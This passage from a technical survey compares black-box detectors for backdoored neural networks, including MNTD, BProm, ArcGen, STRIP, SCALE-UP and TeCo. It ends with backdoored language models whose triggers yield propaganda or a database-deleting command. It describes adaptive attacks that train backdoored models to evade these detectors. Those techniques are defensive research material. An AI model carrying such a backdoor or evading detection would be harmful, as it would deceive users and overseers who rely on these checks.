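| Film reviews | One or two inserted words | 0.892 | 0.5 or less |

Xu and colleagues do not explain the clean-only version's failures. One likely cause is the query tuning. Because the training set contains no backdoored models, the tuning tends to produce queries on which clean models agree, and backdoored models may well give the same answers to those queries.

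MNTD's film review result requires more than ordinary query access. Gradient steps can't adjust discrete words, so MNTD feeds numbers into the layer that represents words inside the model, and a service that accepts only text doesn't allow this.

### Attacks that MNTD had not seen

The attacks in the table are the same two types that the shadow models carried, although no suspect model had exactly the same settings as a shadow model. Xu and colleagues therefore ran further tests with attacks that jumbo learning leaves out:

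- **New shapes.** For triggers shaped like an apple, a heart, a diagonal line and so on, the AUROC was 0.97 or higher on MNIST and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10.
- **All-to-all attacks.** The AUROC was at least 0.98 on three tasks, although every backdoored shadow model had a single target label. Neural Cleanse scored about 0.52 on both image tasks.
- **Attacks without poisoned training data.** In the Trojaning attack, the attacker computes a patch that suits an existing model, reconstructs stand-in images from the model and retrains it on them. MNTD scored 0.99 or higher on it. It also scored 0.99 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for a latent backdoor, which stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task.

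The result for all-to-all attacks is the most useful, since these attacks defeat B3D and AEVA. They affect MNTD less because it doesn't look for one trigger that leads to one class. The other tests are easier than they may seem, because all of the unseen triggers are fixed patterns in fixed places, which the sampling formula can express. Yang and colleagues later tested MNTD on WaNet, whose warp the formula cannot express. On traffic signs, MNTD separated WaNet models from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999, as long as it had trained on shadow models of the same architecture.

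MNTD can work without images from the suspect model's dataset. When Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on a different collection of handwritten digits, the AUROC on MNIST stayed at about 0.99. For CIFAR-10, they used ten similar classes from TinyImageNet, and the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patch triggers and from 0.955 to 0.94 for blended triggers.

An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can defeat basic MNTD by adding the meta-classifier's score to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep that score low while it learns the backdoor. Models trained this way always escaped detection, with hardly any loss in accuracy or ASR. To counter this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random weights, which the defender keeps secret and can redraw for each test, and tune only the queries. An attacker can then train only against a meta-classifier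 with different weights. With this defence, the AUROC under attack averaged 0.89 over the nine combinations of task and trigger and was lowest, at 0.76, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

### BProm: teaching the suspect model a second task

MNTD needs many shadow models because it is designed to cover many attacks. BProm, introduced in *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), instead tests for a symptom that different all-to-one backdoors share. It measures how well the suspect model adapts to a second task.

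The adaptation uses a visual prompt, which makes a model classify a new dataset without changing the model's weights. Suppose the suspect model was built for CIFAR-10 and the new dataset is STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The defender shrinks each STL-10 photograph, surrounds it with the same border of coloured noise and sends the result to the suspect model. The defender adjusts the border until the model's first output is highest for photographs in the first STL-10 class, its second output for those in the second class, and so on.

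For this to work, photographs from each STL-10 class have to fall in a different class region of the suspect model. Following Neural Cleanse, Huang and colleagues argue that poisoning distorts these regions by making the target class border all the others. The regions then fit the classes of a clean dataset poorly, and the prompted model makes more mistakes. In their experiments with blended triggers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on STL-10 was 53% when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 40% when 20% was poisoned. This trend fits the explanation, though their table lists no clean model for comparison.

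BProm then follows the common recipe:

1. The defender trains ten clean and ten backdoored shadow models on a small clean dataset, using a single type of attack.
2. The defender learns a prompt for each shadow model by gradient descent on STL-10.
3. The defender learns a prompt for the suspect model from queries alone.
4. Each prompted model classifies the same random sample of STL-10 test images, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) learns from the shadow models' probabilities to tell clean from backdoored.

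In step 3, the defender uses CMA-ES, a gradient-free search that, like the one in B3D, improves a distribution of candidates instead of a single one. Unlike B3D, it also adjusts the distribution's spread. Huang and colleagues give no query count, but testing each candidate means querying the model on a batch of images, so BProm needs more than MNTD's ten queries.

The small clean dataset was 1%, 5% or 10% of the test set for the suspect model's task, or 100 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Training with 20 shadow models took 4.8 hours on one graphics card for ResNet-18. The next table shows the AUROC with 10% of the test set. The shadow models carried only BadNets patches.

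| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blended | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Trojaning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| BPP (slightly reduced colour depth) | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| WaNet | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Adaptive blended | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Adaptive patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

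The two adaptive attacks add some triggered images with their correct labels to the training set to make the poisoning harder to notice. If these results hold up, BProm detects a wide range of triggers after training on only one type, using 1/200 as many shadow models as MNTD.

Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with the table. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues list a poisoning rate of 0.3% for the blended attack on CIFAR-10 and report an AUROC of 1.000. In a separate test of poisoning rates, the AUROC for the same attack and dataset was 0.607 at 5% and reached 1.000 only at 20%. A detector that works at 0.3% should not be close to guessing at 5%. Some averages also don't match the individual results. For ImageNet, the text gives 0.9996, but the individual results average 0.957.

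BProm's performance can depend heavily on the second dataset. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the AUROC for traffic sign models fell to 0.500 for WaNet and 0.867 for BadNets. The change made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 models. A defender can't tell in advance which second dataset will work without building extra backdoored models to test it on. BProm also has trouble with all-to-all attacks, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

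With a 4×4 trigger, the adaptive blended attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 1.6%, so the backdoor did not work. BProm still separated these models perfectly from clean ones, presumably because it responded to some other effect of the poisoned training data. This is useful to a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data, but BProm might also flag a model trained on unusual data that nobody had poisoned.

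### ArcGen and unfamiliar architectures

A defender with query access usually doesn't know the suspect model's architecture, so the shadow models may not match it. Xu and colleagues tested this on a cats-and-dogs task with six architectures, leaving each one out of the shadow models in turn. MNTD's AUROC on the omitted architecture was between 0.81 and 0.90. Yang and colleagues found a much bigger problem on GTSRB, where a version of MNTD trained only on a simple convolutional network scored 0.98 on other networks of that type but between 0.47 and 0.55 on SENet18, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

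They attribute the failure to the use of raw probabilities, which depend on a model's architecture as well as any backdoor. Suppose that, for one query, clean ResNets give "stop" a probability of about 0.2 and backdoored ResNets about 0.5. A meta-classifier might learn to flag any model above 0.35. If clean MobileNets give "stop" a probability of 0.6, it would flag them all.

ArcGen, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, passes the probabilities through two extra layers before the meta-classifier uses them. These alignment layers turn the probabilities into features that should depend on the backdoor and not on the architecture. Three parts of the training work towards this:

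- **An opponent that guesses the architecture.** A separate network, the discriminator, tries to name the architecture of a shadow model from its features. The queries and alignment layers train to minimise the detection loss minus the discriminator's loss, so they improve when the discriminator does worse.
- **Matching backdoors.** The defender plants the same trigger and target label in shadow models of each architecture. Training then pulls the features of these models together by reducing the cosine distance between them.
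- **Random damage.** The defender sets a random share of each shadow model's weights to zero during training, as a crude imitation of other architectures.

The next table gives the AUROC for BadNets patches. Yang and colleagues trained both detectors on shadow models of three architectures: a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18.

| Suspect's architecture | In training? | GTSRB, MNTD | GTSRB, ArcGen | CIFAR-10, MNTD | CIFAR-10, ArcGen |
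|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.886 | 0.976 | 0.706 | 0.943 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.568 | 0.944 | 0.577 | 0.851 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.517 | 0.840 | 0.584 | 0.878 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.517 | 0.618 | 0.517 | 0.745 |

The largest gain over MNTD was for blended triggers on GTSRB with MobileNetV2, where the AUROC rose from 0.546 to 0.971. Yang and colleagues report this increase of 42.5 percentage points as a 42.5% improvement.

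MNTD's 0.706 for CIFAR-10 patches on a familiar architecture is far below the 0.920 that Xu and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues trained it on fewer shadow models, spread over three architectures. Their suspect models were also much more accurate, at about 90% for clean ones compared with 61% in the original experiments. MNTD's original CIFAR-10 results may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on models good enough to deploy.

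On GTSRB with BadNets patches, removing ArcGen's alignment layers cut its AUROC over all six architectures from 0.870 to 0.538, because training against the discriminator no longer converged. Keeping the layers but removing both alignment losses gave an AUROC of 0.736.

ArcGen's performance on a new architecture depends on which architectures it was trained on, and training on more of them doesn't always help. For EfficientNetB0 on GTSRB, the AUROC was 0.618 after training on the three architectures in the table, 0.832 with only ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, and 0.902 when SENet18 was added to those two. Yang and colleagues have no explanation yet, so a defender can't predict which set will work best for an unknown suspect model.

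ArcGen also outperforms MNTD when both the attack and the architecture are unfamiliar. For SIG, an attack that overlays faint stripes, ArcGen's AUROC on MNIST was 0.88 to 0.90 across the three unfamiliar architectures, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for MNTD. An attacker who knew the whole detector and fine-tuned a backdoored model against its score could still reduce ArcGen's overall AUROC on GTSRB to about 0.69.

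### Fewer queries in exchange for computing power

The table compares what each detector needs. The image counts are for CIFAR-10.

| | MNTD | BProm | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images for the suspect's task | 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 22,500 |
| Shadow models | 4,096 | 20 | 1,536 |
| Time to train them | About 14 hours on one graphics card (MNIST) | 4.8 hours on one graphics card | 48 hours on eight graphics cards |
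| Backdoors imitated | Patches and blended patterns | Patches | Patches and blended patterns |
| Queries to the suspect | 10 | A search for the prompt, then a sample of test images | A fixed set |

A defender who uses shadow models needs only a small part of the suspect model's data, and MNTD can use a substitute dataset, but the defender also needs computing power and a guess about the attacker. The data requirement is still larger than the 32 images that DeBackdoor needs. ArcGen assumes that the defender holds 45% of the original training set, because Yang and colleagues found that shadow models trained on little data behave too unpredictably. For a training set of 50,000 images, that is 22,500 labelled images. A defender with that much data could train a usable classifier and might not need the suspect model at all.

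The clearest advantage is the small number of queries. Ten queries cost almost nothing on a commercial service and are unlikely to look like an attack, whereas B3D and AEVA may need millions. The preparation can also be shared across models. A marketplace that checks a thousand digit classifiers can reuse one MNTD meta-classifier for all of them, which works out to less than a minute of preparation per model. A developer with a single model has to do all the preparation for one answer. Each new task needs new shadow models, and even ArcGen needs retraining when the number of classes changes, because its input is a fixed-length list of probabilities.

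The defender also has to guess how an honest supplier would train a clean model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the clean models being tested differed only in their random starting weights. Real suppliers use different data augmentation, training schedules and pre-trained weights, any of which could shift a model's outputs on ten odd-looking queries. Yang and colleagues tested one such mismatch by training ArcGen on models for ten ImageNet classes and testing it on models for ten others. Its overall AUROC for BadNets was 0.76 in that test.

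### A client who knows the training recipe

The defender can avoid this guesswork by deciding how the suspect model is trained. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) consider a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the clean dataset and knows the architecture and every training setting. It then checks whether the company added a backdoor to the model.

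In this study, the company creates each backdoor by adding a whole group of unrelated photographs to one class, for example fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The trained model still recognises horses but also classifies any picture of fruit as a horse. These backdoors have no trigger that an attacker could add to an image, so a search for a small patch would not find them.

The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models. The clean ones follow the agreed recipe and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. For each poisoned one, the authority picks a class at random and adds photographs from a randomly chosen outside category, since it can't know which photographs the company would use. It then compares the suspect with the references:

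1. It runs the suspect and a clean reference model on the same set of images and measures the cosine distance between their logits for each image.
2. It takes the standard deviation of these distances as the distance between the two models.
3. It repeats this for all the clean reference models and takes the median as the suspect's score.
4. It flags the suspect if the score exceeds a threshold, which it sets where the scores best separate its own clean and poisoned models.

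Berta and colleagues measure success with Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, or 26 of 28 models classified correctly. J rose to 1.00 on both datasets when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to mislead it. On Imagenette, only the weaker of two versions of that training gave this score. A perfect score on 28 models is statistically compatible with a true J as low as 0.80.

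Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure and the standard deviation after comparing many combinations on these same datasets, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. For ordinarily trained models, J with test images was only 0.43 on a further dataset of dog breeds and 0.50 on one of faces.

A dishonest company can also hide the backdoor by first training a clean model, then training the poisoned one to give nearly the same logits on clean images. Berta and colleagues tested the authority on 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which were trained this way. With 28 reference models and ordinary test images, J fell to 0.39, or about 70% of models correct. Universal Litmus Patterns reached 0.28 with 180 reference models, but it assumes that the reference models and the suspect share a trigger, which they did not here.

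The authority did better, with a J of 0.68, when it generated images from the suspect model. It searched for realistic images that the model confidently assigned to a class but that differed from the normal members of that class. For a model with the fruit backdoor, this produced fruit-like images for "horse". Generating the images requires gradients, so the version that best withstands evasion needs white-box access, while the version with ordinary test images needs only logits. An interface that returns probabilities doesn't quite provide logits, because converting logits into probabilities discards a constant that affects the cosine distance.

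Berta and colleagues estimate that the test takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the reference models as long as the test task stays secret. They acknowledge that the test could also flag a company that saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed, but argue that customers would want to know about that too. A company that recognises the test can train a model without a backdoor. Even if the company doesn't recognise it, a clean result applies only to the model it trained for the authority, and its other customers can't repeat the test on models trained with the company's private data.

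## Tests of single inputs at run time: STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo

The detectors described so far examine a whole model. Input-level tests instead check each image sent to a model in use. They don't have to search for a trigger, but there is usually time for only tens or hundreds of queries.

Most of these tests alter the incoming image in several ways and measure how the model's prediction changes. They use different alterations and rest on different assumptions about how a trigger responds.

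### STRIP: blending the image with others

A trigger that works on every image should still work when the image carrying it is blended with another. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) bases its test on this idea. In its example, a backdoored model classifies any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The model's predictions varied when a clean 8 was blended with different digits, but were always 7 when the 8 carried the square.

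STRIP makes N blended copies of the incoming image, each with a different image from a clean held-out set, and averages the entropy of the model's answers:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i for copy n, so the test needs score access. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 bits when the model assigns a probability of 1 to one class and about 3.3 bits when it assigns the same probability to every class. The defender flags the image if H falls below a threshold. The next table shows the calculation of H for three classes and two copies, with invented probabilities.

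| Incoming image | First copy | Second copy | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with ambiguous blends | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Triggered | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Clean, with clear-cut blends | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the triggered image but also flags the clean image in the last row. The model gives that image's two copies different labels, as Gao and colleagues expect for a clean image. But the formula measures how sure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies agree. Counting the predicted labels would avoid this mistake and would work with label-only access.

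To set the threshold, the defender measures H for clean images, fits a normal distribution and picks a value that only a small share of clean images, such as 1%, should fall below. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with N = 100. STRIP caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. For the square trigger on MNIST, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, although Gao and colleagues write that misses were always below 1% at this rate. H averaged only about 0.2 bits for clean MNIST images, compared with 0.5 on GTSRB and about 1 on CIFAR-10, so there was less room for a threshold below the clean values.

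STRIP avoids two weaknesses of Neural Cleanse because it does not compare classes or look for a small patch. On CIFAR-10, it caught every image whose trigger was a faint cartoon spread over the whole picture. In a model with ten triggers, each for a different label, it missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the image. Gao and colleagues planted a source-specific backdoor that made a model classify triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" but hardly affected ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP can't reliably detect such a trigger without triggered examples to learn from. Blending in a picture of a ship presumably hides some of the features that the trigger depends on. All-to-all attacks pose a similar problem, because the model's output depends on the original class as well as the trigger.

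STRIP also did badly in later tests with less visible triggers. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measured its AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. Guessing would score about 0.5. WaNet may evade STRIP because its noise mode trains the network to ignore warps that differ from the trigger, and blending a warped image with an unwarped one alters the warp.

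An attacker can also target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues added blended copies of the poisoned images, with random labels, to the training set. STRIP could then no longer distinguish triggered images from clean ones, and the ASR remained at 99.95%. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum, which a defender would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to match the two entropy distributions during retraining that is meant to avoid this rise.

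### SCALE-UP: making the image brighter

SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by a constant and caps the results at 1, the maximum. At a factor of 3, every value above a third goes to full brightness. As the factor grows, the image washes out, and the model usually changes its prediction if the image is clean. Guo and colleagues found that the prediction tends to stay the same if the image contains the trigger.

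The test works for a black and white patch because multiplication leaves 0 at 0 and the cut-off leaves 1 at 1, so the patch stays the same while everything around it fades. This doesn't explain why the test works for a warp. Guo and colleagues offer a proof for kernel regression, the same stand-in for a deep network that AEVA's theory used, but it covers the case where poisoned training images are almost as numerous as clean ones. Their test still worked on successful BadNets triggers when the attacker poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

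The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

SPC = copies with the same label as the original ÷ all copies

Guo and colleagues give 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as an example set of factors. Suppose the model labels an image "truck" and gives the same label to all five brightened copies except the fourth, which it labels "ship". The score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If a clean image of a bird keeps its label only at the lowest factor, its score is 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first image but not the second.

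SCALE-UP needs only predicted labels and can run without clean images. In some classes, even clean images keep their predicted labels when brightened, so a defender who has 100 clean images per class can adjust for each class's usual score. This adjustment raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933. The table compares the adjusted version with STRIP.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP | TinyImageNet, STRIP | TinyImageNet, SCALE-UP |
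|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.947 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.911 |
| Physical (patch varies in place and look) | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| TUAP (adversarial pattern over the whole image) | 0.671 | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.925 | 0.501 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.949 |

SCALE-UP does about as well as STRIP on patches and far better on WaNet and ISSBA. Its weakest results are for TUAP. Brightening may erase a faint pattern wherever the image reaches full brightness, but this explains the weak results only in part, if at all, because it should also hurt detection of ISSBA.

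An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the network to give brightened triggered images their correct labels. This training cut the AUROC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.467, but it also made the backdoor fragile, and slight random noise sharply reduced its ASR. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest adding noise to incoming images, though an attacker could try to train the backdoor to withstand noise too. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another attack that SCALE-UP detected poorly, but its evidence is a comparison of 20 images with and without the trigger.

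### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP both flag an input if its predicted label is unusually stable when the input is altered. TeCo, introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, flags an input if its label is much more stable under some kinds of corruption than others. They tested backdoored models on images altered with 15 common corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most corruptions, while triggers kept working under some and failed quickly under others.

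For one incoming image, the test runs as follows:

1. Apply one type of corruption at severity 1, then 2, and so on, until the predicted label changes.
2. Record that severity, or 6 if the label never changes.
3. Repeat for all 15 types and take the standard deviation of the recorded numbers.
4. Flag the image if the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

With four types of corruption, the predicted label of a clean image might change at severities 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 1 and 6, a standard deviation of 2.5. But if the trigger survives every corruption, the image would give 6 each time and a standard deviation of 0, so TeCo would classify it as clean. STRIP should be good at catching such a trigger, so there is reason to use the two tests together.

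Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets, with two architectures for each. The table gives the AUROC for one of the architectures, ResNet-18.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, TeCo | GTSRB, STRIP | GTSRB, TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Blended | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.883 | 0.917 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.947 |
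| Input-aware (trigger depends on the image) | 0.283 | 0.905 | 0.310 | 0.956 |
| WaNet | 0.395 | 0.915 | 0.356 | 0.954 |
| LIRA | 0.555 | 0.953 | 0.778 | 0.997 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.868 | 0.641 | 0.943 |

TeCo's advantage is its consistency. Its AUROC averaged 0.943 over all the experiments and was lowest, at 0.682, for plain BadNets patches on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. A detector that never queries the model, and only looks for unnatural frequencies in the image, did better than TeCo on several attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, this detector scored 0.989 for BadNets and 1.000 for the input-aware attack, but 0.566 for WaNet.

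Like SCALE-UP, TeCo needs only labels and no clean images, but without clean images the defender has little basis for choosing the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 throughout, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly. On TinyImageNet with the ResNet, it classified 65% correctly, although its AUROC was 0.969. TeCo almost always ranked triggered images above clean ones there, so the low accuracy came from a poorly chosen threshold. A defender with some clean images could measure their scores and set a better one.

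An adaptive attacker can train the network to react to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. For BadNets, this reduced TeCo's AUROC to 0.576 but also cut the model's clean accuracy to 51%. Liu and colleagues conclude that such attacks harm the model's performance. This conclusion is less convincing for ISSBA, where one version of the attack cut the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.591 while clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8% and the ASR from 97.2% to 91.7%, losses that many attackers would accept. The same version did not work on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

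### Five measurements from 30 clean images

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, blame STRIP's failures on blending, which breaks many triggers. They cut and paste instead. Their detector copies the central region of the incoming image onto each of 30 clean images, and the centres of the clean images onto the incoming one. It then uses the predicted labels to compute five metrics:

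- **Robustness:** how often a clean image takes on the incoming image's label after receiving its centre.
- **Weakness:** how often the clean image keeps its own label.
- **Sensitivity:** how often the incoming image keeps its label after receiving a clean image's centre.
- **Inverse sensitivity:** how often it takes on the clean image's label.
- **Noise invariance:** how often it keeps its label when the defender adds random noise.

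The detector repeats this for 16 region sizes and 16 noise levels. Five outlier detectors learn the normal range of each metric from the 30 clean images, and a sixth combines their results. Another 100 clean images help set the threshold. The first two metrics share their pasted images, as do the next two, so testing one incoming image takes 3 × 16 × 30 = 1,440 queries.

Across 15 triggers on five datasets, the new detector's AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992 and was higher than STRIP's for all but one trigger. For an all-to-all attack on MNIST, the new detector scored 0.938 and STRIP scored 0.457. For a photo filter applied to whole traffic signs, the scores were 0.930 and 0.402, respectively.

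Detection of WaNet depended on the noise metric. Without it, the AUROC was 0.508 on CIFAR-10 and 0.746 on GTSRB, compared with 0.924 and 0.992 with all five metrics. On GTSRB, a little noise was enough to stop the warp from working but not to disturb the features of a clean image. A WaNet image can therefore be detected because its label changes too easily, which is the opposite of what STRIP looks for. Fu and colleagues' method can handle both cases because its outlier detectors learn what is normal and flag departures in either direction.

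### Filtering with a reconstructed trigger

A defender who has already run B3D and found a backdoor can use the reconstructed trigger as a filter. Dong and colleagues paste it onto each incoming image and measure how much the model's probabilities change:

S(x) = KL(f(x) ‖ f(x with the reconstructed trigger))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If S(x) is small, the image probably already carried a trigger, and the defender rejects it.

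Suppose the target label is "truck", and the reconstructed trigger raises the probability of "truck" to 0.999 on any image. If the model originally gave a clean ship a probability of 0.01 for "truck" and 0.99 for "ship", S is about 6.8. For a triggered ship already at 0.999, S is 0. S is also low for a clean photograph of a truck. If the model gave it 0.90 for "truck" and 0.10 for "ship", S is about 0.37, and S gets smaller as the model's confidence in "truck" rises. False alarms should therefore occur mostly on clean images that really belong to the target class.

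Dong and colleagues compared this rule with STRIP on their backdoored models and report the AUROC, which they call the AUC:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.933 | 0.494 | 0.713 |
| Rule with B3D's trigger | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Rule with B3D-SS's trigger | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Rule with Neural Cleanse's trigger | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

The comparison is uneven because the rule starts from a trigger that a long search has already fitted to the model, while STRIP starts without one. The rule also works only for that trigger or one with the same effect.

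STRIP's score of 0.494 on GTSRB is hard to explain. Gao and colleagues had no errors on that dataset, and Liu and colleagues measured 0.871 and 0.947 for BadNets on two architectures. Dong and colleagues used very small patches, of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels, but patches of the same sizes gave 0.933 on CIFAR-10. STRIP's results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 also vary, from 0.736 in one of Liu and colleagues' tests to 0.989 in Guo and colleagues'. STRIP evidently depends on details such as the patch, the network and perhaps the strength of the blend, so one result is weak evidence of how well it will work on another model.

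### Queries and false alarms on ordinary traffic

The table compares what the tests need for each incoming image.

| Test | Model output | Clean images | Extra queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | A held-out set | 100 in most tests |
| SCALE-UP | Label | None, or 100 per class | 5 |
| TeCo | Label | None | Up to 75 |
| Five metrics | Label | 130 | 1,440 |
| B3D's rule | Probabilities | None beyond those for the search | 1, after the search |

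A company that runs the model itself can process the altered copies together. When this was done, SCALE-UP took only about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction. Gao and colleagues found that ten copies were enough for STRIP on GTSRB, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction alone. TeCo usually lost little accuracy when it used fewer severity levels, and a single level needs only 15 queries. A customer who pays a vendor per query is still charged for every copy, so SCALE-UP multiplies the bill by 6, and the five metrics multiply it by 1,441.

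False alarms can be a bigger problem than the extra queries, because almost all traffic is clean. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 carry a trigger, and its test catches 99% of triggered images with a false alarm rate of 1%. The test catches 99 triggered images but also flags about 10,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If the service blocks every flagged image, it rejects about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. The same false alarm rate might be acceptable at the door of a secure building, where a guard can check each flagged face. In a car that examines 30 frames a second, it would produce a false alarm about every three seconds.

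The defender cannot always reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold. On MNIST, clean images had an average entropy of 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.074, so zero is 2.65 standard deviations below the average. Under STRIP's normal approximation, any false alarm rate below about 0.4% therefore requires a negative threshold. Entropy is never negative, so the test would flag nothing. With five copies, SCALE-UP's unadjusted score can take only six values. If 3% of clean images keep their label at every factor, and so get the highest score, the defender must accept at least 3% false alarms or switch the test off.

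A high AUROC also does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. With the threshold that Fu and colleagues chose, their detector caught 87% of WaNet images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean ones. For the other triggers, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.83% to 8.3%. They also ran the detector on a clean MNIST model, and accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86%. They call this safe, but the model's owner would lose about three correct predictions per hundred inputs and gain no protection, because the model had no backdoor.

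The test also can't show the owner that a model has no backdoor. Until an attacker uses the trigger, a backdoored model receives only clean images and can respond to them as a clean model would. A buyer who runs STRIP on a thousand clean photographs before deployment learns how many false alarms to expect, but not whether the model is safe. A year without a confirmed attack is equally consistent with a clean model and with a trigger that nobody has used yet.

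A single correct detection gives the defender an image with a working trigger. The defender can paste parts of that image onto clean images to find out which part changes the label. If the trigger is a fixed patch, a few hundred queries may be enough to confirm the backdoor and identify its target label.

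## Language models tested through their text outputs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one token and adds it to the text. A trigger in the prompt can make a backdoored model write propaganda or a command that deletes a database.

B3D and similar methods search for a trigger once per target label. A language model has no list of labels, because the target can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹ possible targets of that length.

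The trigger is also harder to search for. A search can change a pixel's brightness in small steps, but it can't change one word gradually into another, and a text trigger can have any length and appear anywhere in the prompt. The trigger must also make the model produce every token of the target in order, and an early wrong token changes everything generated after it. Shen and colleagues adapted five gradient-based methods to search for the trigger and the target together. They tried four of these on one poisoned model, and the searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. Over 122 models, the five methods had an average AUROC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A defender without gradients is unlikely to do better with the same search.

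Some words also lead a model to a particular answer without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive". Such words resemble the patch that turns a 3 into an 8, and a detector has to exclude them.

The harmful output may not be a fixed text. A backdoored model might write negatively about one politician in different words each time, or take a harmful action when it controls other software. The defender then needs a person or another model to judge whether the attack has succeeded.

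Many interfaces return only text, which is equivalent to label-only access. Some also provide limited score access by returning token probabilities, usually for only the most probable tokens.

### Feeding a model its own output

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only the model's text outputs. The defender sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Each query starts a new conversation. The defender flags the model if any answer looks malicious.

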